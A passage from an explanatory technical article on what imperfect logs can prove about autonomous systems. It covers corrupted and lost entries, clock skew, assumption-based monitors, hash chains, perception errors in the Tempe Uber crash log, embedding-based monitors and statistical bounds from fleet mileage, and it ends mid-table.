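Corruption is easier to handle if we know how many entries it can affect. Suppose a rule requires at least three brake tests, and up to two log entries may be corrupted. A log with five brake tests proves that at least three took place. Ferguson and colleagues prove that, in general, when up to $l$ entries may be corrupted, $k + l$ logged occurrences are enough to establish $k$ real ones, and no weaker condition on the log is enough.

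A log of events cannot prove that something never happened if even one of its entries may be corrupted. For example, if the log shows no deletions, the suspect entry may originally have recorded one.

A second copy of the log can help even if both copies may contain errors. Suppose a drone transmits the same readings over two radio links. The first may swap two neighbouring entries, and the second may corrupt one entry. Ferguson and colleagues prove that if both links deliver the same sequence of readings, and no two of those readings could be true at the same moment, then all but the last are correct. A swap within the sequence would misplace two entries, and the second link could have reproduced at most one of those errors. The last entry remains doubtful because the first link may have swapped it with the entry after it.

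Ferguson and colleagues show that loss, repetition and corruption together can turn any non-empty log into any other, so nothing can be proven from a log without some limit on these errors.

### Imprecise timestamps and several clocks

Whether logs can prove that a system met a deadline depends on how closely its clocks agree. Suppose a vehicle must brake within 1 s of detecting a person. The camera's computer logs a detection at 10.00 s, and the brake controller logs braking at 10.95 s. If the two clocks may differ by up to 0.1 s, the real delay was between 0.85 and 1.05 s, so the verdict is inconclusive. A logged delay of at most 0.9 s would prove compliance, and one above 1.1 s would prove a violation.

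Two entries from the same clock are easier to compare, because a constant offset cancels out. Separate clocks also drift apart. A clock that runs fast by 20 parts per million gains 1.7 s a day, so synchronising it once a day isn't enough to check a rule about tenths of a second.

Clock errors also weaken the bound between samples. If each timestamp may be off by $\varepsilon$ seconds, two samples logged $\Delta$ seconds apart may actually be $\Delta + 2\varepsilon$ apart, which lowers the bound by $L\varepsilon$. For the delivery vehicle, an error of about 3.3 ms uses up the remaining 0.05 m.

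When engineers merge logs from several computers, the order of events can be uncertain. For example, an approval server might log an approval at 14:00:00.40, and a software agent might log a deletion at 14:00:00.55. Sorted by time, the merged log satisfies the rule that every deletion needs an earlier approval. But if the clocks agree only to within 0.25 s, the deletion may have come first. A monitor should check both orders and return a definite verdict only if both give the same result. When many events occur close together, the number of possible orders grows as fast as it does for concurrent processes.

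Better logging can establish the order of the approval and the deletion even if the clocks are inaccurate. If the server issues an unpredictable code with each approval and the agent has to log that code with the deletion, the deletion must have come after the approval, because the agent could not have known the code earlier.

Ghosh and André's method accepts a time interval instead of an exact timestamp, but consecutive intervals must not overlap, so the order of the samples is always known. A merged log like the one from the server and the agent would not meet this condition.

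### Facts that never reach the log

A log may also lack information because no sensor could supply it. Monitors often treat a statement as false when it doesn't appear in the log. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2024) uses a simulated rover that inspects barrels of nuclear waste to show how this can go wrong.

In one log, a rover is at barrel 1 and then at barrel 2, with no entry for a cut in barrel 1. A standard monitor treats the missing entry as evidence that barrel 1 was intact and that the rover was right to move on. But if the camera's view was blocked, the log doesn't show whether the barrel was intact. The log also records that the rover turned back to base for decontamination, with no entry for gamma radiation. The monitor reports a violation because the rover is allowed to abort the mission only if there is gamma radiation,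 but the radiation sensor may have failed.

Ferrando and Malvone replace each statement with two, such as "there is a cut" and "there is no cut". If the log contains neither, the monitor treats the presence of a cut as unknown. The software must therefore record negative findings as well as positive ones.

Some unrecorded events can still be inferred from their effects. Bollig illustrates this with four small systems. Each can indefinitely report $p$, which we can read as "operating normally". Each can also have one internal fault that no sensor registers. The systems differ only in what follows the fault, and some then report $r$, "emergency mode".

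| System | Reports at and after the fault | What a log of normal reports alone rules out |
|---|---|---|
| $S_1$ | Two normal reports, then emergency mode for ever | A fault before the last two entries |
| $S_2$ | Normal reports for ever | Nothing |
| $S_3$ | One blank entry, then normal reports for ever | A fault anywhere in the log |
| $S_4$ | Normal reports for any finite time, then emergency mode for ever | Nothing |

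A system is diagnosable if an observer who knows how it behaves will eventually learn of every fault. With $K$ for "the observer knows" and $O$ for "once in the past", the condition is

$$G(\text{fault} \rightarrow F\, K\, O\, \text{fault}).$$

$S_1$, $S_3$ and $S_4$ are diagnosable, and $S_2$ isn't. $S_3$ is diagnosable even though it never enters emergency mode, because the blank entry reveals the fault.

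$S_4$ meets the definition, but its emergency report can take arbitrarily long. If a log from $S_4$ ends with only normal reports, an investigator can't rule out a fault at any point in it, as with $S_2$. For finished logs, the useful property is diagnosability within a fixed number of steps, which only $S_1$ and $S_3$ have.

Engineers can check this on a model before they build the recorder, and add a sensor if necessary. The result is reliable only if the model is accurate. If the engineers believe they have built $S_1$ but have built $S_2$, they will take a long series of normal reports as proof that almost no fault could have occurred.

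### Verdicts under stated assumptions

Every inference so far depends on an assumption, such as a maximum speed or a known reaction to faults. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues, 2024) makes the assumption an input to the monitor. This assumption describes the runs that the engineers consider possible, and may come from design models or operating data. The monitor considers only runs that fit both the assumption and the log. It returns one of the usual three verdicts, with "inconclusive" renamed "unknown", or a fourth, "out-of-model", if no run fits both.

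One of their examples has two kinds of event, $a$ and $b$. Read $a$ as a passed brake test and $b$ as a brake fault that never appears in the log, and measure time in minutes. The requirement is that a test is passed within the first 10 minutes and no fault occurs within the first 20:

$$F_{[0,10]}\, a \;\land\; G_{[0,20]}\, \neg b.$$

The log can't show faults, so without an assumption the verdict would remain "unknown". Here the assumption is that no fault occurs in the first minute or within ten minutes of a passed test. The log shows a passed test at minute 0, another between minutes 6 and 7, and a third between minutes 15 and 16.

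The first test rules out a fault until minute 10. The second rules one out from minute 7 at the latest until at least minute 16, and the third from minute 16 until at least minute 25. These periods leave no gap, so the monitor can return "satisfied" at minute 16, even though two of the test times are imprecise. If the third test had taken place between minutes 17 and 18, a fault at minute 16.5 would have been possible and the verdict would have stayed "unknown".

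The verdict "out-of-model" means that the assumption has failed. If faults did appear in the log and one came five minutes after a passed test, no run could fit both the log and the assumption. The verdict would be the same even if the fault came after minute 20 and the requirement held. Cimatti and colleagues conclude that the engineers should refine the assumption in such cases.

If we assume that the gap never changes faster than 15 m/s, the delivery vehicle's log is out-of-model because of the step from 6.6 to 9.0 m. A monitor without this fourth verdict could wrongly report "satisfied". It would search for a run that fits the log and the assumption but breaks the requirement, and it would find none because no run fits both the log and the assumption.

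However, a monitor can detect a false assumption only if the log contradicts it. In the brake example, the monitor would still return "satisfied" if a fault occurred five minutes after a passed test and left no trace in the log. Anyone who reports such a verdict should also state the assumption and the evidence for it from outside the log.

### Protection against later changes

After a collision, the vehicle's owner or manufacturer may have a reason to edit the log. Cryptography can make such edits detectable. A hash function turns data of any length into a short value, and with a good one it is practically impossible to find two inputs with the same value. In a hash chain, the hash of each entry $e_i$ also depends on the previous hash:

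$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i),$$

where $\|$ joins two pieces of data. If someone changes a logged gap from 4.8 to 5.8 m, the hash of that entry changes, and so do all the hashes after it.

A hash chain alone doesn't stop a forger, who can recalculate every hash from the altered entry onwards. To expose the change, someone outside the forger's control has to hold a copy of a later hash. If the vehicle sends its latest hash to a regulator every minute, nobody can change an earlier entry without causing a mismatch. Entries written since the last transmission remain unprotected, and after a collision those are the ones investigators need most. A forger could also delete them, because a shortened chain is still valid.

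A digital signature shows that someone with access to a secret key signed the data. If the vehicle signs each hash, someone without the key can't produce a replacement log, but a manufacturer that keeps a copy of the key can. Malicious software on the vehicle may also be able to have false entries signed as it writes them.

When these measures work, they prove that the entries have not changed since a certain time, but not that the entries were true. If the software logged a gap of 5.8 m when the real gap was 4.8 m, a hash chain preserves the wrong number. The measures also do not prove that the software recorded everything, because an event that never entered the log has no hash. In the log of a language-model agent, an unaltered entry may also give a false source for a piece of data.

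An independent recorder can supply some of the missing evidence. A street camera that shows the vehicle 4.8 m from a person contradicts a logged gap of 5.8 m, even if the log's hashes are valid. A second device that only stores the output of the same perception software protects against later changes but repeats every original error. Even two devices with separate sensors can both miss someone hidden behind a van.

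Regulations for vehicle recorders address some of these problems. UN Regulation No. 157, which has applied to automated lane-keeping systems since 2021, requires a record of events such as switching the system on or off, asking the driver to take over and starting an emergency manoeuvre. It also requires the data to be protected against manipulation, including deletion. But a record of these events alone contains no gap or speed measurements, so it can't be used to evaluate G(gap ≥ 5).

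The regulation allows timestamps to be off by one second. If a log shows 10 s between a request to take over and an emergency manoeuvre, the real interval could have been anywhere from 8 to 12 s, unless both timestamps are known to have the same error.

The UN amendment proposed in April 2026 would require camera images only around a triggering event. If a vehicle passes too close to a pedestrian without triggering the recorder, the proposal would not require the vehicle to keep any images of the encounter.

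## When the log was written by a learned perception system

The delivery vehicle estimates its gap from camera images. A neural network trained on labelled examples marks the people in each image, and further software estimates how far away each of them is. The log records only the estimate for the nearest person. A monitor's verdict on G(gap ≥ 5) depends only on these logged estimates, so it can be computed correctly and still be wrong about the actual distances.

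Suppose tests have shown that the logged distance to a detected person is wrong by at most 0.5 m. Every true gap may then be 0.5 m smaller than the logged one, and the lower bound between samples falls by the same amount:

$$\frac{(5.8 - 0.5) + (5.8 - 0.5) - 1.5}{2} = 4.55 \text{ m}.$$

The margin has fallen from 0.05 m to −0.45 m, so the log no longer proves that the requirement was met. It doesn't prove a violation either, because 4.55 m is only the smallest gap consistent with the log. The gap was still at least 5.3 m at every sample, so any violation must have happened between samples. If the smallest logged gap were still 5.8 m at 25 samples a second, the bound would be 5.3 − 0.3 = 5 m, just enough to prove the requirement.

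The figure of 0.5 m has to come from comparing estimates with more accurate measurements, and whether it still holds on a new day is a statistical question. It also describes only the people whom the detector found. Let $P$ be the people ahead of the vehicle, $D$ the ones the detector found, and $d(p)$ the distance to person $p$. Even if every logged distance is exact,

$$\min_{p \in D} d(p) \;\ge\; \min_{p \in P} d(p),$$

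so missing someone can only make the logged gap too large. If the detector finds a person 5.8 m away and misses another 3 m away, the log contains 5.8 and the error is 2.8 m. An engineer can't cover this case with a wider error bar on the logged objects, because the size of the error depends on where the missed person stood, and the log has no entry for that person.

### Wrong values, wrong classes, missed objects and invented objects

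Perception software can log a wrong value, such as a distance that is half a metre too long, or a wrong class, such as "lamp post" for a person. It can also miss an object or log one that isn't there, for example because of a reflection in a shop window. How these errors affect the verdict depends on the formula. The table compares three rules, assuming that the log records braking and the lid correctly.

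| Fault in the log | No person comes closer than 5 m | The vehicle brakes within 1 s whenever a person is within 10 m | The lid opens only while a person is within 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong distance | False pass or false violation | False pass or false violation | False pass or false violation |
| Person logged as something else | False pass | False pass | False violation |
| Something else logged as a person | False violation | False violation | False pass |
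| Person missed | False pass | False pass | False violation |
| Person invented | False violation | False violation | False pass |

The distance and braking rules restrict the vehicle whenever a person is there, so leaving a person out of the log can hide a violation. The lid rule permits opening the lid only when a person is there, so the same omission can make a permitted opening look like a violation. Many traffic rules combine both patterns. Maierhofer and colleagues allow a car to pass on the right if the vehicle on its left is in a queue, which they define by at least three vehicles ahead. If the detector misses one of those three, a lawful pass can look like a violation. An unlawful pass goes unnoticed if the detector misses the vehicle being passed.

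A log can still prove some violations if we know which errors the detector makes. Suppose the detector sometimes misses people but never invents them or mistakes other objects for them, and its distances are accurate to within 0.5 m. A logged distance to a person of less than 4.5 m then proves that the system broke the rule to stay at least 5 m away. A log with no violations doesn't prove that the system followed the rule, because the detector may have missed someone.

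The methods for lost and corrupted entries are of limited help here. Some require an upper bound on the number of wrong entries, but perception faults tend to occur in runs. A detector that misses someone in dark clothes in one frame will probably miss them in the next, which looks almost the same.

### Consistency rules that need no ground truth

Ground truth, the real state of the world, is rarely available for a log recorded on the street. Some perception faults are still visible because real objects are fairly stable. A cyclist doesn't become a pedestrian for a twenty-fifth of a second, and a parked car doesn't vanish from the middle of an image.

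Signal temporal logic is awkward for such rules. Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues point out in *PerceMon* (2021) that it can describe only a fixed number of objects, whereas the number of detected objects changes from frame to frame. Timed Quality Temporal Logic (TQTL), which dates from 2018, adds variables for objects and moments, so a formula can refer to the same object in different frames. Skysong Innovations, which markets inventions from Arizona State University, gives an example: if a cyclist's label has a probability above 70% in one frame, the probability must not fall below 60% in the next five frames.

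Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022), in *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, extended TQTL to Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL). It can also express relations between regions, such as the overlap of two bounding boxes, the rectangles that a detector draws around objects. One of their rules requires that a new object receive a class within one second and then keep it until it disappears. With small changes of notation, the formula is

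$$G\; \forall i@x.\; \big(C(i) = 0 \rightarrow \psi_1\big) \land \big(C(i) > 0 \rightarrow \psi_2\big),$$

$$\begin{aligned}
\psi_1 &= F\big(t - x \le 1 \;\land\; n - x \ge 1 \;\land\; G\, \exists j.\, (j = i \land C(j) > 0)\big) \\
\psi_2 &= G\, \forall k.\, \big((n - x \ge 1 \land k = i) \rightarrow C(k) = C(i)\big).
\end{aligned}$$

The quantifier ∀i@x goes through every object $i$ in the current frame and stores that frame as $x$. Then $t - x$ is the number of seconds since that frame, and $n - x$ is the number of frames. $C(i)$ is the object's class in the stored frame, with 0 for "no class yet". If the object has no class, $\psi_1$ requires it to have one within a second and in every frame after that. If it already has a class, $\psi_2$ requires every later detection with the same identifier to have the same class.

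The formula is slightly stricter than the rule as stated in words. Because $\psi_1$ requires the object to exist in every later frame, a car that first appears without a class and later drives out of view violates it.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues evaluated the formula on six frames from KITTI, a public collection of street recordings. SqueezeDet, a neural network, had detected and classified the objects, and the researchers had numbered them by hand. Object 2 violates the rule:

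| Time (s) | Class of object 2 | Confidence | Left and right edges of its box (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | Cyclist | 0.75 | 479–690 |
| 0.04 | Cyclist | 0.57 | 493–699 |
| 0.08 | Pedestrian | 0.65 | 511–724 |
| 0.12 | Cyclist | 0.59 | 493–705 |
| 0.16 | Pedestrian | 0.80 | 551–658 |
| 0.20 | Cyclist | 0.62 | 506–695 |

The two changes to "pedestrian" seem to have different causes. At 0.08 s the box has hardly moved, so the network probably reclassified the same cyclist. At 0.16 s the box is only half as wide as before and nearly coincides with the previous frame's box for object 3, a pedestrian, so the number 2 probably now refers to someone else.

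The same confusion affects a rule against vanishing, which requires each new object to appear in the next two frames if they fall within a second. Object 4, a pedestrian near the right edge of the first frame, violates the rule because it is missing from the second. But the second frame contains a pedestrian numbered 3 in almost the same place, so the person was still in the log under another identifier. These violations correctly show that something is wrong with the data, but an engineer has to look at the boxes to find out what.

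Formulas can avoid identifiers by matching objects whose boxes overlap in successive frames. Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest a version that also requires the classes to agree, so a rule against class changes would have to drop that condition. They also suggest relaxing the rule where it is too strict, for example by requiring the correct class in only four out of five frames.

PerceMon checks consistency rules while the system is running. Balakrishnan and colleagues connected it to the driving simulator CARLA and to widely used detection and tracking software. They chose scenes in which such software often fails, including a cyclist crossing a poorly lit road after sunset. One rule requires every object detected with a confidence above 0.8, away from the edges of the image, to have been present in the previous frame with a confidence above 0.7. Because the rule only checks objects in the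 current frame against the previous one, it catches objects that appear suddenly but misses a pedestrian who disappears and never returns.

With ten objects in view, the monitor took about half a millisecond per frame to check this rule, so such checks are fast enough for live use. Balakrishnan and colleagues do not report a count of violations, so the experiment does not show how many faults the checks find.

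Another PerceMon rule requires an object's bounding box to overlap its box in the previous frame by at least 30%. As printed, it has the form

$$\forall i.\; \text{previously}\; \exists j.\; \big(i = j \rightarrow \text{overlap}(i, j) \ge 0.3\big).$$

Any object other than $i$ in the previous frame makes the premise $i = j$ false and so satisfies the part after "there exists". The rule can therefore fail only when the previous frame contained no object other than $i$. Replacing "there exists" with "for all" fixes the rule.

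### Consistent but wrong

Even with the right formulas, a log can satisfy every consistency rule and still be wrong. If the software classifies a person as a lamp post in every frame, the log satisfies the rule that an object's class must not change. The rule also can't catch a person the detector never finds, because the log has no entry for that person, and it can miss an object that doesn't exist if the detector reports it with the same class in every frame.

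A detector can get a better result by missing more objects. Deleting an object from every frame of a log may remove a violation of the class rule but can't create one, because the rule then applies to fewer objects. A detector that reported nothing at all would have no violations. Hekmatnejad and colleagues exclude this case before the monitor starts by assuming that the detector always detects objects.

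A log can still reveal that the software missed an object if the software detects it later. In one frame of a scene from nuScenes, another public driving dataset, the camera image shows a car, but the lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, recorded no points on it. The annotations omit the car in that frame and include it in the next. Hekmatnejad and colleagues wrote a rule that a car approaching on the road ahead must also appear in the previous frame, further away. The scene violates the rule, so someone reading the log can tell that the earlier frame was probably incomplete, but the rule would have held if both frames had omitted the car.

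An inconsistent log doesn't prove that the vehicle behaved dangerously, either. The class logged for a cyclist may switch back and forth while the logged distance stays accurate and the vehicle keeps well away. How much the inconsistency matters depends on how the rest of the software uses the class.

### The log of the Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the final seconds from the system's recorded data. The table summarises the entries in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* up to 1.5 seconds before impact.

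| Seconds before impact | Logged class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (lidar) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between static and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
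| 1.5 | Unknown object | Static, partly in the car's path |

Whenever an object's class changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions when predicting its path. It assigned no goal to unknown objects and treated them as static. So although it kept detecting a woman walking across the road, it repeatedly predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane. According to the NTSB, the system determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact.

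Much or all of this log would have satisfied several plausible safety rules. The NTSB lists vehicle, unknown object and bicyclist as the classes the system assigned to her, so a rule to keep a distance from objects classified as pedestrians would never have applied to her, and the log would have satisfied it throughout the crash. The log would have violated the same rule if it had covered all objects. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software predicted no path that crossed the car's, so a rule requiring braking for predicted conflicts wouldn't have applied before then. The log would also have passed a check for reported faults, because the system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip.

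By contrast, the lidar entries alone are enough to find a violation of the class rule, without ground truth. The object received its first proper class after exactly one second, just within the limit, but lost it between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 50 to 75 m away. However, the rule depends on a stable identifier. If the software had assigned a new identifier with every new class, no single object would have changed class, and the log would have passed.

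It is less clear what a live monitor should have done with such a warning. A violation shows that the classification is unstable, not that a person is in the road. Uber, concerned about false alarms, had programmed its system to suppress planned braking for one second after it detected an emergency. A monitor that braked at every change of class would probably have caused many unnecessary stops.

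The investigators could establish what had happened because they had evidence from outside the classification software. Video from a separate forward-facing camera showed the car's front striking the woman at nearly a right angle, and both bicycle tyres had left marks on the bumper. With only the list of classes and predicted paths, they could have seen that the entries disagreed, but not which, if any, was right.

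### Labels made after the fact

A human reviewer or a more capable program can reconstruct more of the scene afterwards than the vehicle could in real time, because they can spend minutes on a single image and use later frames. They can trace a person who is easy to recognise at 5 m back to earlier images in which that person is only a few pixels high. The monitor can then evaluate the same formula on the corrected positions. This requires the original images or sensor readings, because the log doesn't record the position of a person the perception system missed.

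The result is reference data, which stands in for ground truth but has its own errors. For distances, the error bounds add. If the logged gap differs from the reference gap by at most 0.4 m, and the reference gap differs from the true gap by at most 0.1 m, then the logged gap is within 0.5 m of the true gap.

Missed objects are harder to account for. Suppose 1,000 people pass the vehicle and the human labellers overlook 10 of them. If the detector misses the same 10 and another 20, its miss rate against the labels is 20 out of 990, or about 2%, while its real miss rate is 30 out of 1,000, or 3%. The 10 people missing from both records are likely to be those who were hard to see, and therefore those who matter most for safety. A second group of labellers using the same dark images may overlook them too.

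Even widely used reference labels contain inconsistencies. Hekmatnejad and colleagues checked the human labels in the 21 sequences of KITTI's tracking benchmark against the rule that if an object disappears suddenly, and not near the edge of the image, another object must be hiding it. They found inconsistent uses of the label "largely occluded" in all but four sequences. In one sequence of 390 images, the check took less than two seconds and flagged three frames. Such inconsistencies affect any test that excludes largely hidden cars when it counts a detector's misses. They don't necessarily affect a car's labeled position, because the occlusion label describes how much of the car is visible.

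A better model can also replace the human labellers, which makes it practical to relabel thousands of hours of driving. But if it learned from similar images, it may make the same mistakes as the original detector, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that the labels are correct. Claims about a new model also need checking. After the Tempe crash, Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified the pedestrian correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019). This was Uber's own assessment, of a crash its developers already knew about when they revised the software.

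Independent sensors can reveal errors that every analysis of the same images would repeat. In *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*, Schirmer, Torens and colleagues recommend comparing the output of neural networks on aircraft with data from assured sensors, which are sensors with enough evidence of reliability. One of their examples is a physical check that acceleration added up over one second should match the change in velocity. They also include a consistency rule for perception, which requires the software to track a possible landing site for three seconds before classifying it as an alternative place to land.

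When two sensors disagree, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. In Tempe, the radar data led to the class "vehicle" and the lidar data, 0.4 seconds later, to "unknown object", and neither was correct. If the sensors disagree about a distance, the investigator can check G(gap ≥ 5) against the smaller value, which is the safer choice. If only one sensor detected an object, counting it as real avoids a false pass but may produce a false violation.

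### Predicates defined by similarity to reference images

Some requirements are hard to express in terms of a list of detected objects. For example, checking that "the gripper is holding the cup" would normally need a separate classifier. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor et al., 2026) defines such predicates directly on embeddings, the lists of numbers that a neural network called an encoder produces from images. A good encoder gives similar scenes similar embeddings.

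To define a predicate in Embedding Temporal Logic (ETL), an engineer supplies one or more reference images of the situation. Let $Z$ be the set of their embeddings, $z$ the embedding of the current image, $d$ a measure of distance between embeddings, and $\varepsilon$ a threshold. In the usual case, the predicate holds if the current image is close enough to at least one reference image:

$$\delta(z) = \min_{z_g \in Z} d(z, z_g) \le \varepsilon.$$

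The temporal operators then work as usual, and the robustness of the predicate is $\varepsilon - \delta(z)$. In one example, the reference images show an object that the robot has not grasped, and the formula requires the object to remain ungrasped. The threshold is 0.409, and the distances over four frames are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The first three frames satisfy the predicate, but the fourth violates it because the robot has grasped the object.

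These numbers have no physical unit, so a robustness of 0.035 between embeddings, unlike the delivery vehicle's margin of 0.8 m, doesn't show how far an object would have to move to change the verdict. ETL can also still miss a person. If a distant pedestrian hardly changes the embedding, the predicate won't detect them. Nor can an engineer supply reference images of a danger nobody has thought of.

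Kapoor and colleagues call a monitor semantically correct if, for every prefix of every run, it returns the same verdict as a monitor with access to the true states. Such a monitor's verdict on the log would also hold for the world, but this requires that no two states with different correct verdicts produce the same embedding. If an encoder maps a full and an empty gripper to the same embedding, no threshold can separate them. The researchers therefore estimate semantic correctness by testing how often the two monitors agree.

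#### Choosing the threshold

There are two methods for setting $\varepsilon$, both based on runs with known correct answers. One chooses the threshold with the highest F1 score on individual frames:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ counts the frames in which the monitor correctly reports that the predicate holds, $FP$ its false reports and $FN$ the frames it misses.

The other method uses conformal prediction, which turns errors on calibration runs into a bound for a new run. For each calibration run, the engineer finds the largest distance among the frames in which the predicate really holds. Any smaller threshold would miss at least one of those frames. With $n$ runs and an accepted error rate of $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest of these values, where $k = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$. For 40 runs and $\alpha = 0.1$, it is the 37th smallest. If the new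 run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning that the order of the runs carries no information, there is at least a 90% probability that the monitor detects every frame of the new run in which the predicate holds.

This guarantee covers missed frames but not false reports, so its value depends on the formula. For "the robot never enters the danger zone", where the predicate is being in the zone, the guarantee limits the risk of overlooking an entry. For "the robot eventually reaches the goal", a loose threshold makes the monitor more likely to report success when the robot has only come near the goal.

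#### Agreement with ground truth

Kapoor and colleagues first tested ETL on a simulated car whose true position was known. With the F1 threshold, the predicate for reaching a goal agreed with the truth in 98.6% of frames. That sounds better than it is. The other reported figures imply that the car was at the goal in only about 5% of frames, so a monitor that always answered "no" would have agreed about 95% of the time. Precision, the share of the monitor's positive reports that were correct, and recall, the share of real cases it found, are more informative:

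| Predicate | Threshold | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car is at the goal | F1 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Car is at the goal | Conformal | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Car is near the obstacle | F1 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Car is near the obstacle | Conformal | 0.70 | 0.92 |

With the conformal threshold, the monitor found more of the frames at the goal but also made more false reports. It found slightly fewer of the frames near the obstacle. These figures count frames across all runs, so they don't directly test the conformal guarantee, which concerns the share of runs in which the monitor misses no frame.

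On simulated robot arms, F1 was 0.961 for picking up and placing an object, 0.897 for stacking blocks and 0.593 for sorting them. On five recorded tasks from DROID, a collection of demonstrations with real robot arms, ETL reached an average F1 of 0.813 and got the order of the steps right in four. Qwen2-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about images, reached 0.390 and got the order right in two. It is a small model from 2024, so the comparison doesn't show how a current model would perform.

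The reference data for the robot arms are also partly indirect. DROID has no labels for the phases of a task, so Kapoor and colleagues derived them from gripper readings where they could and labelled the rest by hand. They count the robot as holding something when the gripper reading is above 0.5, and as having released it when the reading later drops below 0.15, so a gripper that closes on nothing would count as holding an object.

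A further test on DROID shows how a weak predicate can produce a perfect score. For "the robot has released the object", recall was 1.000 but precision was only 0.162, and the monitor's output matched the reference in only 16.3% of frames, so it was reporting a release in almost every frame. Kapoor and colleagues explain that an open gripper approaching an object looks much like one that has just let go. Yet the monitor scored 100% on whether a grasp was followed by a release. The researchers had selected only episodes that contained this sequence, so a monitor that always reported the sequence would have scored 100%.

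## Statistical conclusions from many recorded runs

Suppose the operator of the delivery vehicle has logs of 3,000 rounds, and accurate reference measurements confirm that the gap never fell below 5 m. The logs alone can't prove that the vehicle keeps this distance on every round, or even on nearly every round.

### A system that fits every log and fails on the next run

The vehicle runs software $S$. A second program, $S'$, could compare its sensor inputs since the start of the round with the inputs from the 3,000 recorded rounds. While they match one of those rounds, $S'$ gives the same commands as $S$. Once they match none, it drives at the nearest person. $S'$ would have left exactly the same logs in the 3,000 rounds, so the logs can't rule it out. Yet it would fail on almost any new round with a person nearby, because no two rounds produce identical camera images.

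The same construction works for any finite number of logs. Engineers could rule it out by testing every possible input, but only if the number of inputs is finite and the system keeps no state between runs. Many systems do keep state, such as a 32-bit counter of the milliseconds since the computer was switched on, which returns to zero after 49.7 days. If the software fails at that moment, a vehicle that restarts every night will never show the fault, however many rounds it drives.

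Although nobody would write $S'$ on purpose, excluding it requires knowledge that the logs don't contain. That knowledge may be about the system, such as the minimum transition probability in Fischer's Markov-chain monitor, or about how the recorded runs relate to future ones. Statistical methods use the second kind.

### Bounds from runs without a violation

Assume that every round violates the requirement with the same unknown probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability that $n$ rounds all comply is then $(1-p)^n$. The larger $p$ is, the less likely a clean record becomes. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the upper bound at 95% confidence:

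$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, about −3.0. For 3,000 clean rounds, the bound is 0.0998%, or about one violation in 1,000 rounds. The program $S'$ still fits the logs, but if the 3,000 rounds had been a random sample of its rounds, it would almost certainly have failed in some of them.

The 95% means that, whatever the true value of $p$, at most 5% of such series of rounds would give a bound below it. As with Fischer's score, this doesn't mean that $p$ has a 95% probability of being below 0.1%.

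With no violations, the bound rises from $3/n$ at 95% confidence to $4.6/n$ at 99%. If one of the 3,000 rounds had violated the requirement, the data would still give a 95% bound of about $4.7/n$, or 0.16%.

Even 0.1% may be too much for a large operator. A fleet that drives 1,000 rounds a day could have one violation every day and still be within the bound. The bound is also weaker if the operator has only the vehicle's own logs. If perception errors keep 30% of violations out of those logs, the logs bound only $0.7p$, so $p$ may be as high as 0.14%.

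### Test miles and fleet data

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applies the same formula to self-driving cars, treating each mile as a trial. In 2013, human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher, an automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph.

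Real fleets will eventually have fatal crashes. Estimating a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, because $(1.96/0.2)^2 \approx 96$. The same 100 cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many, which would take 400 years. Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles at the time. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't demonstrate safety by test driving alone before releasing the cars to the public.

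The required mileage depends on how common the event is. There were 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough for a comparison with that rate.

Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. This is close to 275 million, but the formula also needs the number of deaths, and Waymo's comparison puts deaths and serious injuries in one category. The national death rate is a poor benchmark for taxis in a few cities because it includes freeways and motorcycles.

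Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas. It counts the crashes it must report to the federal road safety regulator, regardless of fault. The human rates come from police reports and traffic volumes for passenger vehicles on surface streets, weighted towards the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes because about 32% of them go unreported. The design follows *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed 2025 paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, which covered 56.7 million miles.

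Waymo reports that its cars were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. Crashes with a serious injury or death were 95% less frequent. The published numbers imply that Waymo's cars had about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

In three cities, Waymo reports no crash with a serious injury or death, and therefore a reduction of 100%. Applying the zero-failure formula to its mileage shows how much each of these zeros is worth:

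| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Upper bound at 95% confidence (crashes per million miles) | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.045 | 0.15 |
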